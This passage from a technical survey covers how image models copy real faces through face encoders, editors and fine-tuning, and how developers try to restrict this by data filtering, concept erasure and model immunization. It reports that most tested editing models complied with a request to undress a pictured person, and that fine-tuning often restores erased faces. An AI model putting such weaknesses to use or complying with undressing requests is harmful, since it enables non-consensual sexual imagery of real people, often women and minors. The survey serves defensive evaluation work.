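A face recognition network provides a better summary for this purpose. It learns to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and different vectors for different people, so its output must leave out much of the lighting and background. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, turns a cropped and aligned face into a vector of 512 numbers (two kilobytes at four bytes per number). *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses this vector to control identity separately from expression. IP-Adapter-FaceID, a later version of IP-Adapter, replaces the CLIP embedding with a face recognition vector.

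This improved the resemblance, but Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) judged in *InstantID* that it was still not close enough. Giving the image tokens more weight weakened the prompt's effect, so they added a second network, IdentityNet, which runs beside the denoising network and adds corrections to its layers. IdentityNet receives the face vector instead of the prompt, and a map of five points that mark the eyes, nose and mouth. The map determines where the face goes. A more detailed map would also have determined the shape of the face and whether the mouth was open.

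InstantID needs one photograph. If the user supplies more, it averages the face vectors from all of them, which generally improves the result. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared it with celebrity LoRAs from Civitai and called the results competitive based on example pictures, but gave no scores.

### Separating the face from the photograph

Developers usually trained these adapters by cropping a face out of a picture and asking the model to reconstruct that picture. The easiest way to do this is to copy everything in the crop, including the expression and the angle of the head. As a result, both IP-Adapter and InstantID kept an unsmiling face unsmiling when asked for a smile, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Turn That Frown Upside Down*.

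Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) had already tried to prevent this in *PhotoMaker* by training on several different photographs of each person. They downloaded about 100 pictures for each name on a list of celebrities. PhotoMaker turns each reference photograph into a vector, merges it with the vector for a class word such as "woman", and puts the stack of merged vectors into the prompt in place of that word. The method also worked on 25 people who were not in the training data.

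One experiment with PhotoMaker shows why identity similarity can mislead. The researchers trained a version on altered copies of the target picture instead of different photographs of the person. This version copied more and scored higher on identity similarity, 60.4 out of 100 compared with 53.6 for the normal version, but its faces varied less from picture to picture. A safeguard test that relies on identity similarity alone could therefore overstate how well a tool depicts someone in new situations.

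Wang, Li and colleagues later applied the same fix to InstantID. They fine-tuned it on about 40,000 pictures of 1,626 celebrities, always training it to produce a different picture of the person from the one supplied. The model could then add a smile or turn the head while keeping the likeness about as well as before.

Inserting a face can also change unrelated parts of the picture, such as the background, lighting or artistic style. To reduce this, *PuLID* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates two images from each training prompt, one with the face and one without, using the same starting noise. Training penalizes differences in how the network responds to the prompt, and separately penalizes finished faces that do not resemble the reference.

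The penalty on differences lowered identity similarity slightly, from 0.761 to 0.733, but raised the similarity between the pictures with and without the inserted face from 0.624 to 0.812. On the same 120 portraits, InstantID reached an identity similarity of 0.725 and IP-Adapter-FaceID reached 0.619. On another set of 50 portraits, both scored about 0.61, while PuLID scored 0.659. Guo and colleagues measured all this with a recognition network that was not used to train PuLID. That makes the scores more credible, because a model can learn to make pictures that score well on the network used in its training but don't look more like the person to anyone else.

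Later work adapted face encoders to newer base models. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *InfiniteYou*, found that changing the attention layers of FLUX, as IP-Adapter does, made pictures worse and weakened the effect of the prompt. Their system instead adds the identity as corrections to the outputs of the model's blocks, leaving the attention layers to handle the text. They trained it on 43 million real portraits and then on 2 million synthetic pairs, partly to reduce copying.

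Other systems extend what the user can control:

| System | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StoryMaker* | Keeps clothing, hair and body the same from picture to picture |
| Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto* | Places several people at chosen positions and keeps their features from mixing |
| Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facial Consistency* | Balances the influence of the face against that of clothing and body shape |
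| *MYSTIQUE* (2026) | Puts a person's face into another picture, with that picture's pose, expression and lighting |

The additions can reduce facial similarity. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, StoryMaker scored 67.4 out of 100 for facial similarity, while InstantID, which handles only the face, scored 73.9. MYSTIQUE, from November 2026, runs on a FLUX.2 [klein] model and accepts several photographs of the person. In all these systems, as in IP-Adapter, a developer trains the network once and each user supplies the faces.

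### Editors that accept a photograph directly

Many current models can copy a face without a separate adapter. An image editor takes one or more pictures and an instruction, such as "show this person on a beach", and returns a new picture. Open editors include Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, FireRed-Edit, FLUX.2 [dev] and FLUX.2 [klein], which all appear in *Beyond Plausibility* (2026), a comparison of editing models from October.

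In a typical editor of this kind, the autoencoder converts the photograph into latent tokens. These join the tokens of the prompt and the noisy picture in one sequence, and the attention layers connect them all. A scar or the pattern on a shirt can carry over along with the shape of the eyes, because the photograph isn't first reduced to four tokens or a 512-number face vector.

The disadvantage is that the model has no separate record of who the person is. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026), researchers asked FLUX.1 Kontext, an older editor, to change a feature of someone's face and place the person in several scenes. The change varied between pictures, and the researchers attributed this to the missing record.

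Editors also lose resemblance when they have to generate details the photograph does not show. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested five models on celebrity portraits. Facial similarity fell by 28.7 to 32.7 percent on average for four of them and by more for the fifth. Most models preserved the face best when changing the hair and worst when changing the pose.

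As with face encoders, a high identity score may only mean that the editor changed little. An open version of FLUX.1 Kontext had one of the highest identity scores in *FED-Bench* (2026), which tests edits to facial expressions, because it barely changed the expressions. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) used editors to preview cosmetic surgery. FLUX 3 had the highest identity score, 0.862, but it mostly returned the original photograph when the prompt described a facelift.

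Errors accumulate when a user edits the same picture repeatedly. Ren, Zhang and Xia measured this for GPT-Image-2, a closed OpenAI model, in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026). Its identity similarity fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four further edits. Similarity was also lower for small faces, at 0.56 for those that took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, compared with 0.71 for large faces. Open editors probably have the same weaknesses, since they also work from the photograph alone, but Ren and colleagues tested open models only with LoRAs.

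### Comparing fine-tuning, face encoders and editors

Li, Cao and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics card, a Tesla V100, using four photographs of each person. DreamBooth took 1,284 seconds (about 21 minutes) to produce a personalized picture, while IP-Adapter took 12 seconds and PhotoMaker took 10. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but fine-tuning methods like DreamBooth would still require training for each new person.

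It is less clear which method gives the best resemblance. In the same test, IP-Adapter scored 67.1 out of 100 for identity similarity, PhotoMaker 61.8 and DreamBooth 49.8. The DiffLoRA study described in the previous section, however, ranked DreamBooth, trained through a LoRA, above PhotoMaker. Both teams were promoting their own methods.

In the most recent comparison, Ren and colleagues trained LoRAs for each of about 300 people on three open models, including FLUX.2, and compared them with closed editors that received one photograph. The LoRAs improved resemblance for several of the models, but the pictures often looked less realistic and followed the instructions less closely. When a picture included several people, resemblance fell most with the LoRAs.

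This test has its own bias. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells the competing system that ranked first. The LoRAs for two of the three models used only the recommended default settings, and the editors had only one photograph to work from when they generated a new scene. The results suggest that fine-tuning can still give a closer resemblance, but it takes more photographs and more time, and the pictures are sometimes worse.

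| | Fine-tuning | Face encoder | Image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs needed | Usually several, often 20 or more | One, though more can help | One, though some accept more |
| Training for each person | Yes, about 21 minutes for DreamBooth on a V100 | None; a picture took 10 to 12 seconds on a V100 | None |
| New poses and expressions | Good if the photographs are varied | Often copies the photograph, unless training used different pictures of each person | Resemblance falls most when the pose changes |
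| File left behind | A checkpoint or LoRA of the person | None | None |

The last row needs one qualification. A user could save the face vector but would gain little, because the encoder can recalculate it from the photograph almost instantly. The adapter file does not change with use, whoever appears in the pictures.

### What people asked editing tools to do

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied how people use such tools on Hugging Face. Besides storing models for download, the site hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three investigations.

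They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. These figures cover only safeguards in a Space's code. A model could still refuse a request because of its training.

The researchers tested whether nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces would refuse such a request. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short instruction to make the person topless while keeping the face and pose. Seven of the nine complied. One picture and one prompt can't show how often a model would refuse in general, but the researchers didn't try to disguise the request or get around a safeguard.

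For the last investigation, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only error messages. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73 percent of the submissions as sexual, and the researchers checked part of the model's work by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. The model classified 6.7 percent of the sexual requests as targeting a minor.

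Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable in comparison with Spaces that are advertised that way, but the share may be lower for image editing in general. People whose requests other services refuse have a reason to try unfamiliar tools, and someone who received the error message may have reworded the request and sent it again. The researchers could not determine how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, hundreds of visitors, some perhaps counted more than once, evidently expected an ordinary editing tool to undress someone.

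Two days after the study appeared, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Hugging Face, citing the findings and questioning what the company was doing to protect women and children.

### The limits of removing likeness files

Only 3.6 percent of the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces involved recognizable individuals. The rest concerned people like the schoolteacher, who may never have had a likeness model on any site. Hosts could not have prevented these requests by deleting every likeness model, because the tool worked directly from a photograph that each user supplied.

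Better detection of likeness models would not help either. A host can check a file's description for a celebrity's name or its weights for traces of a face, but a face encoder or an editor contains neither for a person whose photo a user will upload later. The host could remove the general tool, but that would also end its legitimate uses. If the host runs the tool on its own computers, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, it can filter requests and results instead, but it can't do this for copies that users download and run themselves.

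Removing likeness files still has some effect, because a LoRA can combine what many photographs show, including a side view of the face, a tattoo or the person's build, whereas most face encoders capture only the face. This matters most to someone who wants a long series of consistent pictures, or full-length ones in which the face is small. Phota Labs' results also suggest that storing an identity helps. Its system creates a profile of a person from several photographs and reuses it with different image models. According to Ren and colleagues, this raised GPT-Image-2's identity similarity from 0.64 to 0.78 in newly generated scenes.

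A LoRA is also easy to share. Its maker collects and sorts the photographs once, and anyone who downloads the file can then depict the person without needing photographs or knowing how to train a model. Deleting the file from a popular site makes this harder for people who haven't already saved a copy. Deletion does little to stop someone who has one clear photograph of the teacher and wants a single picture.

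## Restricting real faces in the base model and testing whether it holds

A developer can try to keep real people's faces out of a base model by choosing the training data or by editing the finished weights. To find out whether either measure works, the developer needs a test that can tell a picture of one person from a picture of someone who looks similar.

### Identity similarity

The identity similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the vectors that a face recognition network such as ArcFace produces. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the faces of two unrelated people usually score near zero.

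An image model produces a different picture each time, so a tester has to average over several. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, measured how well four open models reproduce public figures from their names alone. For each name they calculated

$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\cdot e_{\mathrm{gt}}$$

Here $e_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the embedding of a real photograph of the person, $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated picture, and $k$ is the number of pictures (four in this study). Every embedding has length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine.

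The study covered 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure. People whose pages had more views tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. For one actor, two versions of SDXL scored above 0.37, while two FLUX.1 models scored below 0.07 and produced generic faces.

### Setting a match threshold

A similarity score of 0.37 means little unless the tester knows how photographs of two different people usually score. To find out, testers usually collect photographs of many people and calculate the similarity of pairs that show different people. The false-match rate of a threshold is the share of those pairs that score above it. The tester chooses an acceptable rate and finds the threshold that produces it. With 10,000 pairs and an acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, the threshold is the score that only ten pairs exceed.

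Some pairs that show the same person score below the threshold, and their share estimates what proportion of real likenesses the test will miss. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more likenesses. It also makes any safeguard look better, because fewer pictures count as matches, so the tester should set the threshold before seeing the results.

The false-match rate applies to a single comparison. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester who compares each picture with a list of 1,000 protected people should expect about one false match per picture. Searching a list therefore requires a much stricter threshold than checking one person.

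The choice of strangers used to set the threshold also matters. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026), which tested whether AI tools can reconstruct the covered part of a face, calibrated its scores on pairs of different people of the same gender and race. Tests of image models need the same precaution because a model prompted with an unfamiliar name often generates a face that fits the gender and ethnicity the name suggests. A threshold based on random pairs could count some of these invented faces as matches for the real person.

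Face recognition networks also work better for some groups than for others. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely SDXL's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled real photographs of them. The correlation between these ratings and the networks' identity similarity scores was 0.56 overall, but 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. A test that relied on the score alone would therefore be less reliable for women, who were most of the people users tried to undress in AI Forensics' study. Testers should report results for each group separately and have people check a sample of the pictures.

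### Scores that measure something else

DINO and CLIP scores, which many papers on image models report, are poor measures of identity because neither network was trained to tell people apart. The caption "a brown-haired woman on a beach" fits many different women, so CLIP's training does little to separate them. *Arc2Face* (2024), which describes a model that generates faces from recognition embeddings, reports that methods based on CLIP struggle to preserve identity unless the prompt describes the person in detail.

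Studies of concept erasure often use CLIP differently, to measure how well a picture fits a prompt that contains the erased name. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a new method lowered this score for one celebrity to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for an earlier method. A lower score means the picture fits the prompt less well, but it doesn't measure whether a viewer would still recognize the person.

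Even a face recognition network can give misleading scores if developers also used it to build the system being tested. *LAFR* (2025), a study of restoring damaged portraits, calls this "metric leakage" and reports that training against ArcFace improved the ArcFace-based score but made the pictures worse. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem with PuLID. An adapter that takes ArcFace embeddings as its input has a similar advantage in an ArcFace test. The error can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is, because an erasure method trained to lower an ArcFace score might do so without changing the face much to a human viewer. Testers should therefore use a network that was not used to build either the tool or the safeguard. The mask-removal study repeated its main measurements with a second network, AdaFace.

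Adapters that copy the reference photograph's pose or gaze also get inflated scores. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) addresses this by comparing the generated pictures only with other photographs of the same person.

### A test in three stages

The test should use the faces of consenting volunteers or synthetic faces. Synthetic faces avoid the problem of consent, but a base model doesn't link them to names, so a developer can't directly test name erasure on them. The developer could first train a synthetic person into a private copy of the model and then try to remove that person, or could test on public figures whom the model already reproduces and who agree to take part.

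The first score comes from the model before it is restricted. Without that score, a low score later doesn't show that the restriction worked, because the model may never have been able to draw the person. Alper and colleagues developed a way to check whether a model has memorized a person, without using a photograph. They generate several pictures from a name and measure how much the faces differ from one another. If the model has memorized the person, the faces tend to look alike. They also measure how closely the average face resembles the average faces for other names.

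Used together, the two measures distinguished real names from similar-looking invented ones with 79 percent accuracy on SDXL and 72 to 75 percent on the other models. For the more famous half of the names, accuracy on SDXL rose to 90 percent. The combined measures are useful for surveying many names, but Alper and colleagues advise against relying on them alone to decide whether a model has memorized a particular person.

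After the restriction, the tester scores the model again with the same prompts and starting noise. The tester should also score people not on the list, and some pictures without people, to detect damage to the rest of the model.

The tester measures the third score after fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures shows whether the model accidentally regains the ability to depict a removed person, while fine-tuning on a volunteer's photographs shows whether the restriction makes it harder to create a likeness model. In both cases, the tester should fine-tune an unrestricted copy in the same way for comparison. If both copies reproduce the volunteer equally well, the restriction gave no protection against personalization, even if the second score was good.

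### Leaving people out of the training data

Bria, an Israeli company, trained its FIBO models on 479 million licensed images. According to Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the suppliers guarantee that the images show no public figures and that identifiable people have signed releases. Bria also removes names and other identifying metadata. FIBO's text encoder and autoencoder came from other companies, and Bria does not vouch for their training data. However, neither component by itself links a name to a face.

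A user who types a film star's name into FIBO should therefore get a stranger's face. But users can still fine-tune the model on anyone's photographs, and Bria has published fine-tuning code.

A less drastic measure is to keep the photographs but remove the names from their captions, so the model has no name to connect with a face. This may be why FLUX.1 reproduces celebrities so poorly. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that Black Forest Labs rewrote the captions or deleted names, but do not confirm it. The faces remain in the training data, so a description of someone's office or best-known role might still produce a resemblance. Textual inversion might find a vector for a face the model has learned without a name.

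Blurring every face would go further. A model trained this way would not learn what a sharp face looks like, and a few photographs of the teacher would hardly be enough to teach it. Of these measures, only this one is likely to hinder a likeness model of a private person. But the model would also draw blurred faces for everyone else, which would rule out most legitimate uses. Someone with a large collection of portraits could probably teach it to draw sharp faces and then share the new checkpoint.

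All three measures have to be in place before training starts. According to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours on a data-center graphics card. A developer is unlikely to retrain a model over a complaint about one person, which explains the interest in removing people from a finished model.

### Concept erasure: redirecting a name

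Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method from 2024, changes what a name does inside the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. Instead of deleting the face, it makes the name work like a general term such as "a person". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, write its objective as

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\Delta}\;\left\|(W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\right\|^2+\left\|\Delta C_0\right\|^2$$

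$W$ is one of the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys or values, and $\Delta$ is the change to it. Each column of $C_1$ is the text vector of a name to erase, and the matching column of $C_*$ is the vector of its replacement term, called an anchor. The columns of $C_0$ are the vectors of names the model should keep. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries.

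The first term is small when the edited matrix responds to an erased name as the original matrix responded to the anchor. The second term is small when the edit hardly affects the names in $C_0$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix directly:

$$W+\Delta=\left(WC_*C_1^{\top}+WC_0C_0^{\top}\right)\left(C_1C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

This works whenever the inverse exists. The method requires one calculation for each matrix, with no photographs or training. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, it took about two seconds for 100 celebrities.

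Editing only the model's response to the name can leave traces of it elsewhere in the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens and the other words also carry some of the name's meaning. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

Lu and colleagues' method, MACE, first removes these traces with a calculation like UCE's, which makes the surrounding words behave as if the prompt contained a general term instead of the name. It then trains a separate LoRA for each name, using eight pictures generated by the original model. This training makes the name's tokens have less influence on the part of the picture where the person appears.

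Lu and colleagues concentrated this training on the later steps of image generation, when the individual face emerges. In the first steps, the model draws only a vague outline that could become almost anyone, so changing those steps could also affect people who share the erased person's first name.

Finally, MACE merges the 100 LoRAs into the model. It fits a single set of matrices to respond to each name as that name's own LoRA would, while keeping the response to other prompts unchanged. Averaging the LoRAs made them interfere with one another, and a celebrity detector then recognized only 32 percent of the pictures of people who should have been unaffected. Better merging raised this to 62 percent, and concentrating the training on later steps raised it to 85 percent.

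SPEED, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, edits the model directly, as UCE does. UCE balances erasure against damage to other names, but SPEED allows only changes that have no effect on the names it protects. These changes lie in the null space of $C_0$, the set of directions for which the second term of the objective is exactly zero. The null space shrinks as the list of protected names grows. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text vector has 768 entries, so 100 protected names with independent vectors leave 668 directions. SPEED therefore protects only the names that the edit would affect most, along with slight variations of them.

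Li, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using a design from the MACE study. They erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities and checked 100 others who were supposed to remain. For each group, they generated 500 pictures from five simple prompts and ran them through the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which names the celebrity in a picture.

| Share of pictures recognized | Erased, list of 10 | Others, list of 10 | Erased, list of 100 | Others, list of 100 |
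|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| UCE | 0.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| MACE | 1.6% | 87.7% | 4.8% | 80.2% |
| SPEED | 1.8% | 89.1% | 5.9% | 85.5% |

UCE's results for the erased people look perfect, but it damaged the model's ability to draw much of anything, which also keeps the erased faces away. With 100 names on the list, the detector recognized only about a fifth of the pictures of everyone else, and ordinary scenes no longer matched their captions well. Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem with ESD, an older method based on fine-tuning, which suppressed the erased celebrities but produced many pictures that no longer showed a face.

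MACE and SPEED came much closer to removing only the people on the list. SPEED took 5 seconds to process 100 names, and MACE took about 29 minutes. Both did more damage when the list was longer, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could become a problem with thousands of names. The results apply only to people the detector can name. Lu and colleagues chose celebrities it recognized almost perfectly in the original model's pictures, so the test did not cover less famous people whom the model might reproduce less reliably.

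Researchers are still trying to limit the damage that erasing one person does to other faces. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* attributes the problem to the general facial structure that all identities share in the model. When its method erased one actor, pictures of another actor changed less than half as much as with an earlier method (5.89 compared with 13.11 on FID, a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ). *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erased ten celebrities using many different prompts for each, which removed them more thoroughly and preserved others better than using the names alone.

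Words with several meanings are another difficulty. *UnHype* (2026), which used the same 200-celebrity design, also tried to erase nudity, and in doing so partly suppressed pictures of nude-colored lipstick and naked mole rats. Erasing a celebrity whose surname is an ordinary word could cause similar trouble.

### Why erasure does not cover a private person

Adding the schoolteacher's name to $C_1$ would change almost nothing, because the name already produces a stranger. If a user later trains a LoRA of the teacher on the edited model, each affected matrix becomes

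$$W+\Delta+BA$$

The erasure is in $\Delta$, and the LoRA stores the teacher's face separately in $BA$. The LoRA needs only a base model that can draw faces in general, an ability that good erasure methods are designed to preserve. SPEED's 85.5 percent for other celebrities is a success for the developer, but it also means the model remains suitable for personalization.

The same applies to an erased celebrity once a user has photographs for fine-tuning or for a face encoder.

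*PIU* (2026) extends erasure to models that take a face embedding as input. It retrains the model so that a protected person's embedding produces a different, chosen face. On Arc2Face, this removed the target identities without the damage to images of other people that earlier methods caused. The method could work for the teacher too, since it doesn't depend on a name, but the developer would first need the teacher's photograph.

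To hinder fine-tuning on an unknown person, a developer would have to change how the weights respond to further training, which the next section covers.

### What returns after fine-tuning

Erasure can fail even if nobody tries to undo it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, using the celebrities and prompts from the MACE study. They then fine-tuned each edited model on pictures of randomly chosen celebrities they had not erased, to imitate a user who wants to improve the model and has no interest in the erased people.

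| Method | Erased celebrities recognized after erasure | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Suppose a user generates 1,000 portraits from the names of celebrities erased with MACE. In the original model, the detector would recognize about 965 of them, based on the 96.48 percent that Lu and colleagues measured. It would recognize 42 after erasure and 391 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would therefore bring back 349 of the 923 recognizable portraits that erasure removed, or 38 percent. The same calculation gives 98 percent for ESD.

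EraseDiff shows why a test needs the third stage. It suppressed every erased celebrity at first, which was better than MACE, but more than two thirds of the pictures were recognizable after fine-tuning. The developer could not have predicted this from the second score.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified, linear model. Erasure suppresses certain directions in the weights. Fine-tuning on new pictures moves the weights in other directions, and if these overlap even slightly with the suppressed ones, some of the erased ability comes back. Faces have much in common, so fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities is likely to cause such an overlap. The proof applies only to the linear model, but it fits the experimental results.

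UCE held up much better. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because UCE redirects the name itself in the cross-attention layers, whereas most of the other methods rely on fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning can reverse. They found that the erased faces did not return when the later training used a LoRA, and returned only slightly when it updated all the weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that UCE ruined most other faces when the list reached 100 names, so its durability is not enough reason to use it. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings that kept the models useful after erasure, so the two groups probably did not test the same version. A developer would have to measure durability and damage on the same edited model. SPEED also edits the matrices directly and might last as well as UCE while doing less harm, but it was not among the seven methods.

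Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Many newer models process text and picture tokens together and have no separate cross-attention matrices to edit. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3, one of these newer models, but showed only example pictures and no celebrity scores.

### Reasons to restrict names anyway

Many people who use an image model never fine-tune it. If they type a politician's name to make a fake arrest photograph and get a stranger, they may give up. Unlike a filter, the edit stays in a downloaded model until someone changes the weights, on purpose or by accident.

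Restricting real faces in the base model helps famous people most, because the model can reproduce them by name. Restricting a short list of the people most often targeted would do little damage to other faces, judging by the results for ten names. But photographs of famous people are easy to find, so the restriction helps less as more models accept reference pictures. It also blocks satire and news illustration along with the fakes.

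Erasure is most useful on a hosted service, where users can't fine-tune the weights unless the company lets them. The main risk is then that a routine update by the company will restore the model's ability to generate faces erased from an earlier version, so the company should repeat the test after every round of training.

### What developers of open models say they do

Bria's exclusion of public figures is unusual because it is aimed at likenesses in general, while Black Forest Labs concentrates on abusive pictures. The company's training summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), reports more than a billion images and describes filtering to reduce personally identifiable information, but does not mention filtering faces or public figures.

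Black Forest Labs had outside testers examine its FLUX.2 models. Human reviewers checked whether images showed an undressed person who could still be identified from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. The company reports that its models had fewer than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models. This is evidence about sexual images of real people and of children, but the test did not count an ordinary clothed portrait as a failure.

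Black Forest Labs' newest open model is easy to personalize. According to the October announcement, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), it has a base version intended for fine-tuning and accepts up to ten reference pictures. Both features have many legitimate uses, but they also let a user supply a face that the developer left out.

The remaining restriction is Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which forbids realistic depictions of real people that are sexual, degrading, misleading or otherwise abusive, unless the person has given verified, documented and informed consent. It also forbids unlawful use of a person's likeness, and applies to modified versions of the models. A user who makes a harmless portrait of the teacher without asking would break the policy only if the portrait was unlawful where the user lives.

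## Making a face harder to learn: hardened weights and altered photographs

A user with photographs can still teach a model someone's face after the developer has erased that person's name from it. Two defenses try to disrupt that training. A developer can harden the base model before release, so that fine-tuning it on a chosen subject gives poor results. People can also alter their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on those copies fails to learn their faces. Hardening applies to any photograph of the subject, but only when the user trains that particular model. Altered photographs could disrupt training on many models, though a user can still train on any unaltered copies.

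### Training a model to learn badly

In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) looked for model weights that still generate good images but are a bad starting point for fine-tuning on one chosen concept. They called this immunization.

To find such weights, the developer has to simulate the future user:

$$\max_{\theta}\;L(x_1,c;\,\theta,\phi^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;L(x_2,c;\,\theta,\phi)$$

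Here $\theta$ stands for the developer's weights and $\phi$ for the numbers that the user's fine-tuning changes, such as those in a LoRA. $L$ is the denoising error on pictures of the concept with the caption $c$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two separate samples of those pictures. In the expression on the right, the simulated user trains $\phi$ to make the error as small as possible, and in the one on the left, the developer chooses $\theta$ so that the error stays large even after that training.

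Solving the user's problem completely after every change to $\theta$ would take too long. Zheng and Yeh let the simulated user take one training step per round, continuing from the previous round. The developer then changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(x_1,c;\,\theta,\phi)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and only the cross-attention layers change. When Zheng and Yeh left out the simulated user and only raised the error, the model also produced poor pictures after fine-tuning on a different object.

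### What hardened models withstood

Zheng and Yeh started with versions of Stable Diffusion from which ESD had erased one of ten kinds of object, such as parachutes. They then fine-tuned each version with a LoRA on 20 pictures of the erased object. After three passes through the pictures, a classifier recognized the object in 45.5 percent of the unhardened models' output, up from 1.3 percent before fine-tuning, and in 2.2 percent of the hardened models' output.

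In a longer test, the hardened models' pictures still resembled the erased objects and art styles less after 20 passes, or 400 training pictures counting repeats. The face models in the Anti-DreamBooth study described below were trained on five times as many, so this is weak evidence that hardening would survive ordinary training on a face.

The team also hardened models against ten particular objects, such as one chair or one purse, and none of the ten was a person. They then fine-tuned the models on four to six photographs of each object. By DINO's measure, the hardened models' pictures resembled the object 37 percent less after textual inversion, 28 percent less after DreamBooth with a LoRA, and only 12 percent less after full DreamBooth training. After full DreamBooth training, the hardened model also reproduced two of the ten objects better than the original did.

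Hardening also damaged the model's other abilities. A model hardened against one of the erased objects drew the other nine recognizably in 49.3 percent of cases, down from 70.6 percent. Fine-tuning on other subjects seemed to suffer less. But Zheng and Yeh measured this by comparing the hardened model's pictures with the original model's, not with the real objects, so it's unclear how well fine-tuning would work for a legitimate user.

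Later methods are designed to do less of this damage and to resist more kinds of fine-tuning. *GIFT* (2025) preserved unrelated concepts better than IMMA did, and it does not simulate any one fine-tuning method. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) simulates a range of datasets, methods and settings.

Other researchers have concentrated on how long the protection lasts. According to Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, users in practice run thousands of training updates and so overcome the earlier defenses. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make each harmful update smaller than the one before. Suppose the first update moves the weights by a distance $a$, and each later one is at most $\rho$ times as long as the last,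 with $\rho$ below 1. All the updates together can then move the weights no farther than

$$a+a\rho+a\rho^2+\dots=\frac{a}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the limit is ten times the first update, however long the user trains, provided the updates keep shrinking. Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning and left the model usable for harmless training. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* has a similar aim but uses a "trap" in which training settles before the model has learned the subject.

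### When the user trains differently

All these methods depend on how well the developer's simulation matches what users later do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested that dependence. (They are a Virginia Tech team, not the group that developed SPEED.) They fine-tuned hardened and unhardened copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on artists' styles and calculated

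$$\text{similarity gap ratio}=100\times\frac{U_0-U_1}{U_0}$$

where $U_0$ is how closely the unhardened model's pictures resemble the style after fine-tuning and $U_1$ is the same score for the hardened model. A ratio of 20 means that hardening lowered the resemblance by a fifth.

When the fine-tuning matched the simulation, the ratio averaged 20 for IMMA and 30 for CLAMP across five styles. With pictures of the same styles from another source, it fell to 13 and 21. These lower figures better reflect real use, since a user will almost always have pictures the developer never saw.

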